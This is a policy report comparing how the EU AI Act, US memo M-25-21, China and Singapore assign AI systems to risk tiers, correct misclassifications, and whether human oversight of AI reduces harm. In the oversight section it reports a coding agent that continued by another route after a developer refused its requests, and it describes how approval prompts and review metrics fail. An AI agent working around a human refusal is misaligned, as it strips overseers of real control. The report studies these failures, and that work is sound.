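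The profiling exception also protects people other than the subjects of the decision. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for hiring decisions that depart from company policy. That task could qualify for the exemption, but the tool stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions. Osborne Clarke notes that recruitment and credit assessment systems usually profile people in some way, which would leave few of them eligible for the exemption.

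If the system does no profiling, it must meet at least one of four conditions. The Commission interprets them narrowly and gives examples of tasks that meet them and tasks that don't.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Could not be exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
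| It improves the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing officials where completed eligibility checks differ from earlier ones | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

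Human review alone can't exempt a system, but it matters for the condition on past decisions. A system exempted under that condition may lead someone to change a completed assessment only after proper human review. The Commission expects the reviewer to consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the system's output, and expects the system to explain any discrepancy it flags.

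The provider must also consider what the system is connected to. A component loses its exemption if its output and that of other components together materially influence a decision about an individual. A company therefore can't split a CV screener into a sorter, a summariser and a scorer, and then exempt the sorter because it only sorts. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

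Before putting the system on the market, the provider must document its assessment. The document must describe the system's purpose, explain why the use is on the list, identify the condition that applies and show that the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to an authority on request, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Its decision to exempt the system also frees its customers from the high-risk duties, so no employer that buys the system has to assign someone to oversee it.

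None of these steps involves measuring risk. On the Commission's reading, a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains, and no separate test measures how much. A tool that sometimes files school applications under the wrong grade could harm the children concerned and still be exempt. A provider also can't exempt a ranking tool by proving it is extremely accurate. This makes classifications easier to check, because an authority can look at what the tool does without measuring its error rate, but it doesn't reward providers for making a tool safer.

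### Draft guidelines and a thinner register

The Commission's guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The AI Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February, according to datalawgy's newsletter post *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission released the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

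Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will probably still influence enforcement. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it would need to document its reasons.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus reduced what outsiders can learn about exemptions. Providers must still register systems they claim are exempt, a duty the regulation's preamble calls crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they no longer have to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available, as the original Act required. This seems to save providers little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway.

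### How American agencies decide

M-25-21 leaves classification to the agency that wants to use the AI. The agency's chief AI officer sets up a process for identifying high-impact uses and keeps a central record of them. Agencies must presume that uses in 15 categories are high-impact, and an official who disagrees about a particular use has to notify the chief AI officer in writing.

The Executive Office of the President doesn't require the chief AI officer to approve this determination before it takes effect, but the officer can reverse it at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

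Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag possible fraud, a use presumed to be high-impact. An official might write that caseworkers investigate every flag from scratch, so the flag is not a principal basis for any penalty. Unless the chief AI officer disagreed, the agency could use the tool without the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The public should at least be able to read the reason, which is more than the EU's register now offers.

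The wording may let officials avoid the written notice. The presumption covers only AI whose output is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. An official who believes the fraud flag isn't a principal basis could argue that the presumption never applied, so there was nothing to set aside.

M-25-21 also makes the chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI adoption and overseeing compliance, so the officer is not a neutral check. The memorandum encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. The independent review of impact assessments covers only uses that the agency has already classed as high-impact, and the memorandum requires no such review of a decision that a use is not high-impact.

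### Regulators choose in China, firms in Singapore

In China's sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant sector regulators determine which application scenarios are permissible, according to the Geopolitechs translation. This is a broader power than classifying systems. For a hospital agent, it would presumably involve the health authorities, who might permit agents to summarise records but not to prescribe drugs. The EU generally allows a high-risk use if the provider and deployer meet the requirements, and a regulator doesn't have to permit that kind of use first.

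The difference matters most for uses that nobody foresaw. In the EU, an unlisted use is not subject to the high-risk duties until the Commission adds it. If Chinese regulators work from a list of permitted scenarios, an unlisted use would be prohibited until they approved it. That would be safer but would hold back harmless new products. The Opinions don't specify which default applies.

Companies assess their own compliance for everyday uses, but the Opinions don't specify who decides whether a product is an everyday one. An agent that drafts letters for a bank could count as office software or as part of a sensitive sector, and its developer would probably be the first to decide which. The Opinions also don't specify who will set the boundaries between the agent's decisions and the user's.

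Singapore's general frameworks let the firm that deploys a system both draw the tiers and place the system in one. Dayos, for example, wrote its own three tiers and sorted its IT tickets into them. An outsider can criticise those choices but can't point to an official boundary that Dayos crossed. Banks and insurers also rate their own AI, but under MAS's supervision.

### Who knows the system, and who gains from a low tier

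The main argument for self-classification is that companies and agencies know their systems best. This is convincing for Dayos, which knew better than any regulator which of its IT requests were routine. It is weaker in the EU, where the provider classifies the system but may know little about how a particular customer will use it. American agencies know their own programmes, but M-25-21 acknowledges that they may lack access to a vendor's model, source code or data.

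Organisations that classify their own systems also benefit from choosing a low tier. An EU provider that exempts its system avoids the requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, but must write an assessment and register the system. The provider also controls much of the evidence, because the classification depends on the purpose it states in its own instructions and sales materials.

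Osborne Clarke sees customers as a check on providers, expecting them not to buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. A bank worried about its reputation might well refuse. But an exemption also spares the customer work, so many buyers will have little reason to object.

Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. Fear of those penalties could push cautious providers the other way, into putting harmless tools in the high-risk tier. Nobody knows how providers will weigh these pressures, because the EU's classification rules for Annex III systems don't apply yet.

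Regulators don't save money by choosing a low tier, but they can be slow. The Commission published a draft of its guidelines three and a half months after the final version was due. Technical standards have taken longer. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. These bodies aren't regulators, but their delays show how long it can take to turn a general requirement into something a company can apply.

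A regulator that had to classify every system itself would probably have a long backlog. It would also depend on the developer for most of the facts, so a company could still influence the result through what it chose to disclose. China's Opinions suggest a partial remedy in having third parties test agents and encouraging mutual recognition of the results. Independent testers could give regulators better information, though a tester that developers pay may be reluctant to report results they dislike.

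Public bodies aren't always neutral either. Chinese regulators serve a government that wants rapid adoption of agents, and OMB defined high-impact AI in a memorandum that urges agencies to use more AI. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so the Commission can amend the list, interpret it and check whether the providers of those systems applied it correctly.

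Self-classification is much easier to justify for assigning systems to tiers than for drawing the tiers. The company or agency usually has the facts needed to assign a system. Drawing a tier means deciding how much harm is tolerable and who should bear it, and a software company has no special knowledge of that. It therefore makes sense for a public body to draw the tiers and for the company or agency to assign its own systems, as long as someone independent can review and overrule the assignment. The EU's arrangement for Annex III comes closest to this on paper. M-25-21 has a similar structure, but its main check is an official of the same agency.

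### People without a say

The people a system affects have almost no part in classifying it. A job applicant can't contest a provider's Article 6(3) assessment before it takes effect, and will probably never learn that it exists. Citizens could comment on the Commission's draft guidelines for interpreting the tiers, but probably few job applicants did.

Other public bodies may be able to act for them. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. A body that handles discrimination complaints could therefore ask for a provider's reasons for exempting a hiring tool, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

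China's Opinions give rights to an agent's user, who may not be the person the agent affects. Singapore's general frameworks leave the decision to the organisation. If an American agency wrongly decides that a use is not high-impact, the people harmed by that use also lose the appeal and feedback channels in M-25-21, unless a separate law provides them. They can't rely on the memorandum, because it creates no rights for the public.

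## What happens when a system is put in the wrong tier?

There is no reliable figure for how often AI systems are put in the wrong tier. The EU's classification rules for Annex III uses don't apply yet, and elsewhere outsiders rarely have enough information to check a classification. The available evidence suggests that many systems are hard to classify, and that whether mistakes place systems too high or too low depends on who classifies them and what they stand to gain.

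### What studies of classification have found

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study by the German initiative appliedAI, tested drafts of the AI Act on 106 systems that companies use in their business functions. It rated 18 percent of them high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and left 40 percent unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The uncertainty came partly from the drafts and partly from missing details about the systems.

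In 2026, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final law to a larger sample of 628 German AI startups. Five language models voted on the tier of each product described on the startups' websites, and two people then reviewed the labels. The study classified each startup by its riskiest product, but 69 startups could not be classified even after the review. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk, well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the startups had about four products each, so counting only the riskiest one makes the gap look bigger than it is.

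The reviewers agreed with the models on 501 of the 559 startups. In 57 of the 58 disagreements the models had chosen too high a tier, and in 49 of those they had rated a low-risk startup high-risk. The models missed no startup that the reviewers considered high-risk. But the reviewers started from the models' labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. Nobody considered the Article 6(3) exemption, so some of the 142 startups counted as high-risk may not be.

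Other software also makes the more dangerous mistake of failing to identify high-risk cases. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system missed 12 percent of the high-risk scenarios.

In many hard cases, the right tier depends on how a customer uses the product. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk on a wind turbine. A shift-planning tool may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but become high-risk once it uses employees' characteristics. A correct classification can therefore become wrong after an update or a sale to a new customer.

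Employees who classify their own company's systems also have trouble. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) tested an online questionnaire on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Of the 67 who used it without an observer, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question of whether other EU law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Several of the 11 whom the researchers observed considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. The study didn't measure how many final classifications were correct.

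Even people with legal training agree only partly on how to apply the AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged each document in a set for compliance with the Act. Their agreement score was 0.651, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging compliance rather than tiers, but both tasks require applying the same vague terms to a technical product.

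### New York City's hiring law

The appliedAI researchers gained nothing from a low classification, but employers in New York City benefit from one because they decide for themselves whether the city's law on hiring algorithms covers them.

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would have to have it audited.

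For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have sent their notices by email, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool because their recruiters had enough influence over hiring. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it isn't covered.

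The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

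The 17 problems concern employers that had accepted that the law covered them, so the number that wrongly exempted themselves is still unknown. But an agency that misses most of the faults in published documents is unlikely to find a company that has published nothing. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. One recommendation is to have employers demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could help the department check whether a tool is out of scope.

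### How US agencies label their own AI

Federal agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial copy of the data, lists another 110 that were presumed high-impact but that agencies labelled not high-impact. Agencies took about a fifth of these 555 uses out of the stricter tier. The memorandum M-25-21 lets officials rebut the presumption, so these decisions weren't necessarily wrong.

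The labels also vary in ways that outsiders can't easily assess. Veterans Affairs counts a call-centre voice bot as high-impact. The FBI gives that label to nine of its 27 law enforcement uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Both agencies could be right, depending on what the tools do and how much staff rely on them.

Even a complete inventory may contain little about how well a system works. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. In February 2026, GAO found the required information in the latest inventory from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). But the entries give little detail on how well DHS's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory;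 Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS falls short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

A dispute over federal hiring shows how an AI system can be mislabeled. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely not high-impact. Yet under M-25-21, AI for pre-employment screening and hiring is presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision.

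The right label depends on how staff use the tool's scores, as in the earlier example of 2,000 applications. The memo's view is reasonable if a specialist reads every application and judges it independently, but not if the specialist reads only those with the highest scores. An agency could describe either arrangement as "supporting" evaluation. M-25-21 directs agencies to consider the specific output and its risks, so they can't rely on a general memo to choose the label.

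If an agency labelled its scoring tool as not high-impact, even though its specialist reads only the top-scoring applications, its chief AI officer or an auditor might object. The rejected applicants probably wouldn't know they had grounds to.

### Waivers, pilots and stopping a system

Even a correctly labelled system may lack the required safeguards, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The Executive Office of the President allows this only if a written risk assessment shows that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

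M-25-21 exempts small pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 doesn't define how small or short a pilot must be.

Exceptions were common under the previous memorandum. According to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), 206 uses received extensions of up to a year, about 91 percent of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety. The extensions were not permanent waivers, but the people affected went without the full safeguards in the meantime.

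It is hard to tell how often agencies use waivers now. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared four agencies' compliance plans. Two expected to grant no waivers, and the other two, including DHS, didn't disclose whether they had any. In October 2026, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). M-25-21's limits on waivers still apply, but DHS can now lift the extra restrictions it had set for itself.

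The duty to stop using a non-compliant high-impact system is a strong remedy in principle, but the agency usually has to enforce it on itself, and M-25-21 sets no penalty for labeling a system wrongly.

### How the EU would correct a mistake

Under Article 80 of the EU's AI Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system's classification if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly exempted the system from the high-risk tier. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline, everywhere in the EU where it has sold the system. A provider that fails to do so faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

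Deliberate misclassification can also lead to fines. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it on time faces no fine under Article 80. That is fair, but it lets a provider with a doubtful case claim the exemption first and pay for compliance only if an authority objects.

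Authorities can look for suspicious exemptions in the EU database, although the entries no longer include the provider's reasons. A product won't appear there if its provider wrongly concluded that it had no listed use at all, because the provider won't have registered it. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to open an evaluation.

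Article 82 instead covers systems that are in the high-risk tier and meet every requirement, yet still endanger people's health, safety or rights. An authority can order the company to remove the risk. This corrects for requirements that turn out to be too weak, but only for high-risk systems.

### Recall in China and reassessment in Singapore

China's approach could catch a mistake earliest, because its Opinions on AI agents call for filing and testing in sensitive sectors. A tester might notice that a hospital's "office assistant" also recommends drug doses and send it for stricter review before it harms a patient. But this works only if someone has already recognised that the product belongs to a sensitive sector.

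A company can later recall a faulty agent by disabling it remotely, which is much faster than collecting faulty cars. That prevents further harm but doesn't bring back money the agent has already sent to the wrong account. China's 2023 rules let users of generative AI services report violations to the authorities, but the Opinions create no similar procedure for people harmed by someone else's agent.

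In Singapore, the organisation that chose the level of human involvement is also expected to correct it, for example after its monitoring reveals an anomaly. It can do this within hours, since no authority has to open a case. But an organisation that underestimated a risk may not be monitoring for it, and so may never correct the mistake. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can question a bank's risk rating, but in other sectors an injured person mostly has to sue under ordinary liability law.

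| Regime | Who can detect a wrong tier | How soon | Can the person harmed start the process? | Can anyone lower a tier that is too high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex III uses | Market surveillance authorities | After the system is on the market, and not before December 2027 | They can complain, but the authority decides whether to evaluate | The provider can reclassify its system; the Commission can remove a use from the list |
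| US federal agencies | The chief AI officer, OMB and auditors | Whenever they review a determination or inventory | Not under M-25-21 | An official can rebut the presumption in writing |
| China, AI agents | Regulators in sensitive sectors, companies elsewhere | Before use if testing applies, otherwise after a problem | Users of some services can report violations | The Opinions set out no procedure |
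| Singapore | The organisation, and MAS in finance | As soon as monitoring shows a problem | Mainly by suing | The organisation can relax its own controls |

### Few procedures move a system down

Article 80 of the EU AI Act has no counterpart for over-classification. If a provider wrongly puts a harmless product in the high-risk tier, no authority has to point out the mistake, and the provider may keep paying to meet requirements that don't apply to the product.

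Rating a low-risk system as high-risk can be expensive. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 on compliance for one high-risk product in the first year. If the 49 low-risk startups that the language models rated high-risk had each spent that much, the total would have been roughly €11 million to €16 million. Many are probably smaller and would spend less, but they would also have less money to spare. Their customers might have to assign overseers to tools that need very little oversight.

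Over-classification understandably gets little attention, because an authority is blamed for missing a harmful system but rarely for delaying a useful one. The mistake costs the company money, but a small company may lack the legal expertise to spot it, and lawyers may advise it to stay in the higher tier to be safe.

The written rebuttal used by American agencies is the clearest procedure for moving a use to a less strict tier, but it also lets an agency move a use that belongs in the stricter one. Abolishing it would leave harmless tools under unnecessary rules, so a better safeguard would be for someone outside the programme to check a sample of the determinations.

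### Can later correction make up for a wrong first guess?

Incident reports could reveal classification errors, but the duty to report often depends on the classification. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A provider that has wrongly exempted its system will assume it has no such duty. Likewise, M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring for adverse impacts only for high-impact uses. In both cases, the misclassification removes a safeguard that might have exposed it. A reporting duty that applied to every tier would avoid this, but would mean more paperwork for low-risk products.

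Reports also work much better for some harms than for others. Everyone involved knows when a delivery robot hits someone, but when a hiring tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, the candidate sees an ordinary rejection and the employer sees nothing unusual. People can usually detect such errors only by comparing many decisions.

Liability has the same weakness, because people can't sue over a decision they don't know a machine influenced. It can also discourage companies from looking for problems. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine under New York's law at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more. An employer that suspects its tool is biased may therefore risk the fine rather than publish an audit that applicants could use against it in court.

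Correcting a misclassification late may be good enough if people can discover the harm and money can repair it. If a misclassified billing tool overcharges customers by €5 a month, the company can refund them once someone notices. Speed matters more if a benefits tool wrongly refuses 40 families a month. The authority will have 120 cases to reopen if it finds the fault after three months, and 960 if it finds it after two years. Back payments will help, but some families may have lost their homes by then.

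Later correction cannot undo a death from a missed diagnosis or make leaked medical records private again. Liability helps with such harms only by making companies more careful beforehand, and a company that has sincerely rated its system low-risk has little reason to take extra care. Safeguards that don't depend on the system's overall tier are more useful. For example, Singapore's framework suggests requiring an agent to stop for approval before any irreversible action, which still works when the company has underestimated the agent's overall risk.

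## Does requiring a human reduce harm?

Putting a system in the right risk tier protects people only if the oversight required in that tier works. Graded and uniform rules both rely on human reviewers to catch a useful share of an AI system's errors. In practice, that share can be large or close to zero, and some reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

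In the best-known critique of these rules, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some let officials depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these forms of human oversight works reliably, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override their risk assessment tools, they often do so to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

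The second part of the critique is political: officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the errors can adopt a tool they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. The reviewer then takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

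Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval. Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine cites cases of British child welfare experts correcting bad advice and drivers taking over from autonomous cars heading into danger.

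The political argument is also weaker against the EU's AI Act than against California's rules. The Act requires risk management as well as oversight, while California's rules don't apply if a capable reviewer is involved in the decision.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. About a third decided without AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both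 and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

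Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pick up its biases. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to do, wouldn't solve that problem. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

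The reviewers in the experiment had little chance to be useful, though, because they saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did, while a real recruiter can interview someone or call a former employer. But a University of Washington study that used résumés supports the same conclusion. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people who screened candidates for 16 kinds of job mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when it was moderate.

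### When a person improves on the machine

Whether a person helps depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (both measured as Hedges' g).

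When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = -0.54). One set of experiments in their review shows both outcomes:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

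The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. That is a problem for oversight rules, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that having a person check everything the AI does may be a poor use of that person.

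The evidence on explanations is mixed. They were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 analysis but made no significant difference in the 2024 one. Green also cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice.

A reviewer can also reduce harm while making average performance worse. Suppose an AI recommends drug doses for 1,000 patients and gets ten wrong, one of them fatally. A reviewer who stops the fatal dose but introduces harmless errors in 20 others saves a life, even though overall accuracy falls. Legislators might well want that reviewer, but they would need evidence that reviewers catch severe errors in particular, which most of these experiments didn't test.

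### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents offer evidence from everyday work, because many of them ask the user for permission before they act. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users.

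Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step (human-in-the-loop) to watching and stepping in (human-over-the-loop). It argues that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures less favourably, saying that users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Since neither reason shows how many dangerous actions users stopped, they don't settle which reading is right.

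Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell with approval fatigue, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

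An automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated check by default for many users. The testers also were not risking their own code, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

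Independent research finds similar habits, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the rest, so awareness of danger isn't enough to ensure careful review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

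### What makes review effective

Human review may still work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know when and how to do so, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. In practice, meeting these conditions depends mainly on fairly ordinary features of the job.

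Reviewers need enough time for each case, which depends mostly on how many cases they receive. Someone who receives 420 cases in a seven-hour day has one minute for each. Reviewers might be more critical if they made fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. A plan is easier to read than a string of commands, and users probably care more about it.

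A reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise an error. IMDA warns that people who build software by describing it to an agent may lack the engineering knowledge to check the result. Training can help, but Green cites research showing that it doesn't eliminate automation bias.

Independent information may matter even more. A loan officer who sees only the AI's score and the data behind it can do little except repeat the calculation, but one who has spoken to the applicant may know that last year's missed payments followed an illness. Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's also helps. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this one promising.

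Reviewers also need real authority to refuse. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the limit. If an agent can pursue the same goal after a command is refused, the reviewer has much less power than they appear to have.

Refusing an AI's suggestion must not be much harder than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes agreeing with the AI easier than overriding it. IMDA suggests requiring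 a written justification for high-risk actions, which avoids this problem because it applies to both approvals and refusals.

Finally, the reviewer must want to prevent the harm. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that more motivating and satisfying oversight work could help, but it wouldn't help much if the employer rewards speed.

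### Override rates and response times

Singapore's framework is unusual in suggesting how an organisation could check whether its reviewers are scrutinising an agent's actions. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change those actions and how long they take to respond, and suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of others. A low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping, and short response times may signal automation bias or fatigue.

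IMDA's "may" is important because an override rate alone does not show how careful a reviewer is. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten, for an override rate of 1 percent. A careless reviewer who rejects ten actions at random has the same rate but will probably catch none of the errors. If the agent improves and makes only two mistakes, the perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.2 percent, which looks like negligence. The 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason, since most of the commands were probably safe.

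A high rate of disagreement isn't proof of good oversight either, as the American judges show. Some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree without good cause. Response times are also hard to interpret, because a quick approval may reflect an easy case and a slow one may mean that the reviewer took a break. If managers set targets for either measure, reviewers can meet them without reading anything more closely.

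These measures are useful for deciding where to look. If a reviewer's average time falls from two minutes to ten seconds over a month, it is worth asking them why. To find out whether the review works, the organisation needs to know which cases were wrong. It could plant known errors among real cases, as Anthropic's experiment did, or have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Planted errors must never take effect, and the second method takes staff time, but both measure whether reviewers catch errors.

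### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 war in Iran shows how little time people might have to decide on each strike. The United States used Maven Smart System, Palantir's military targeting software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

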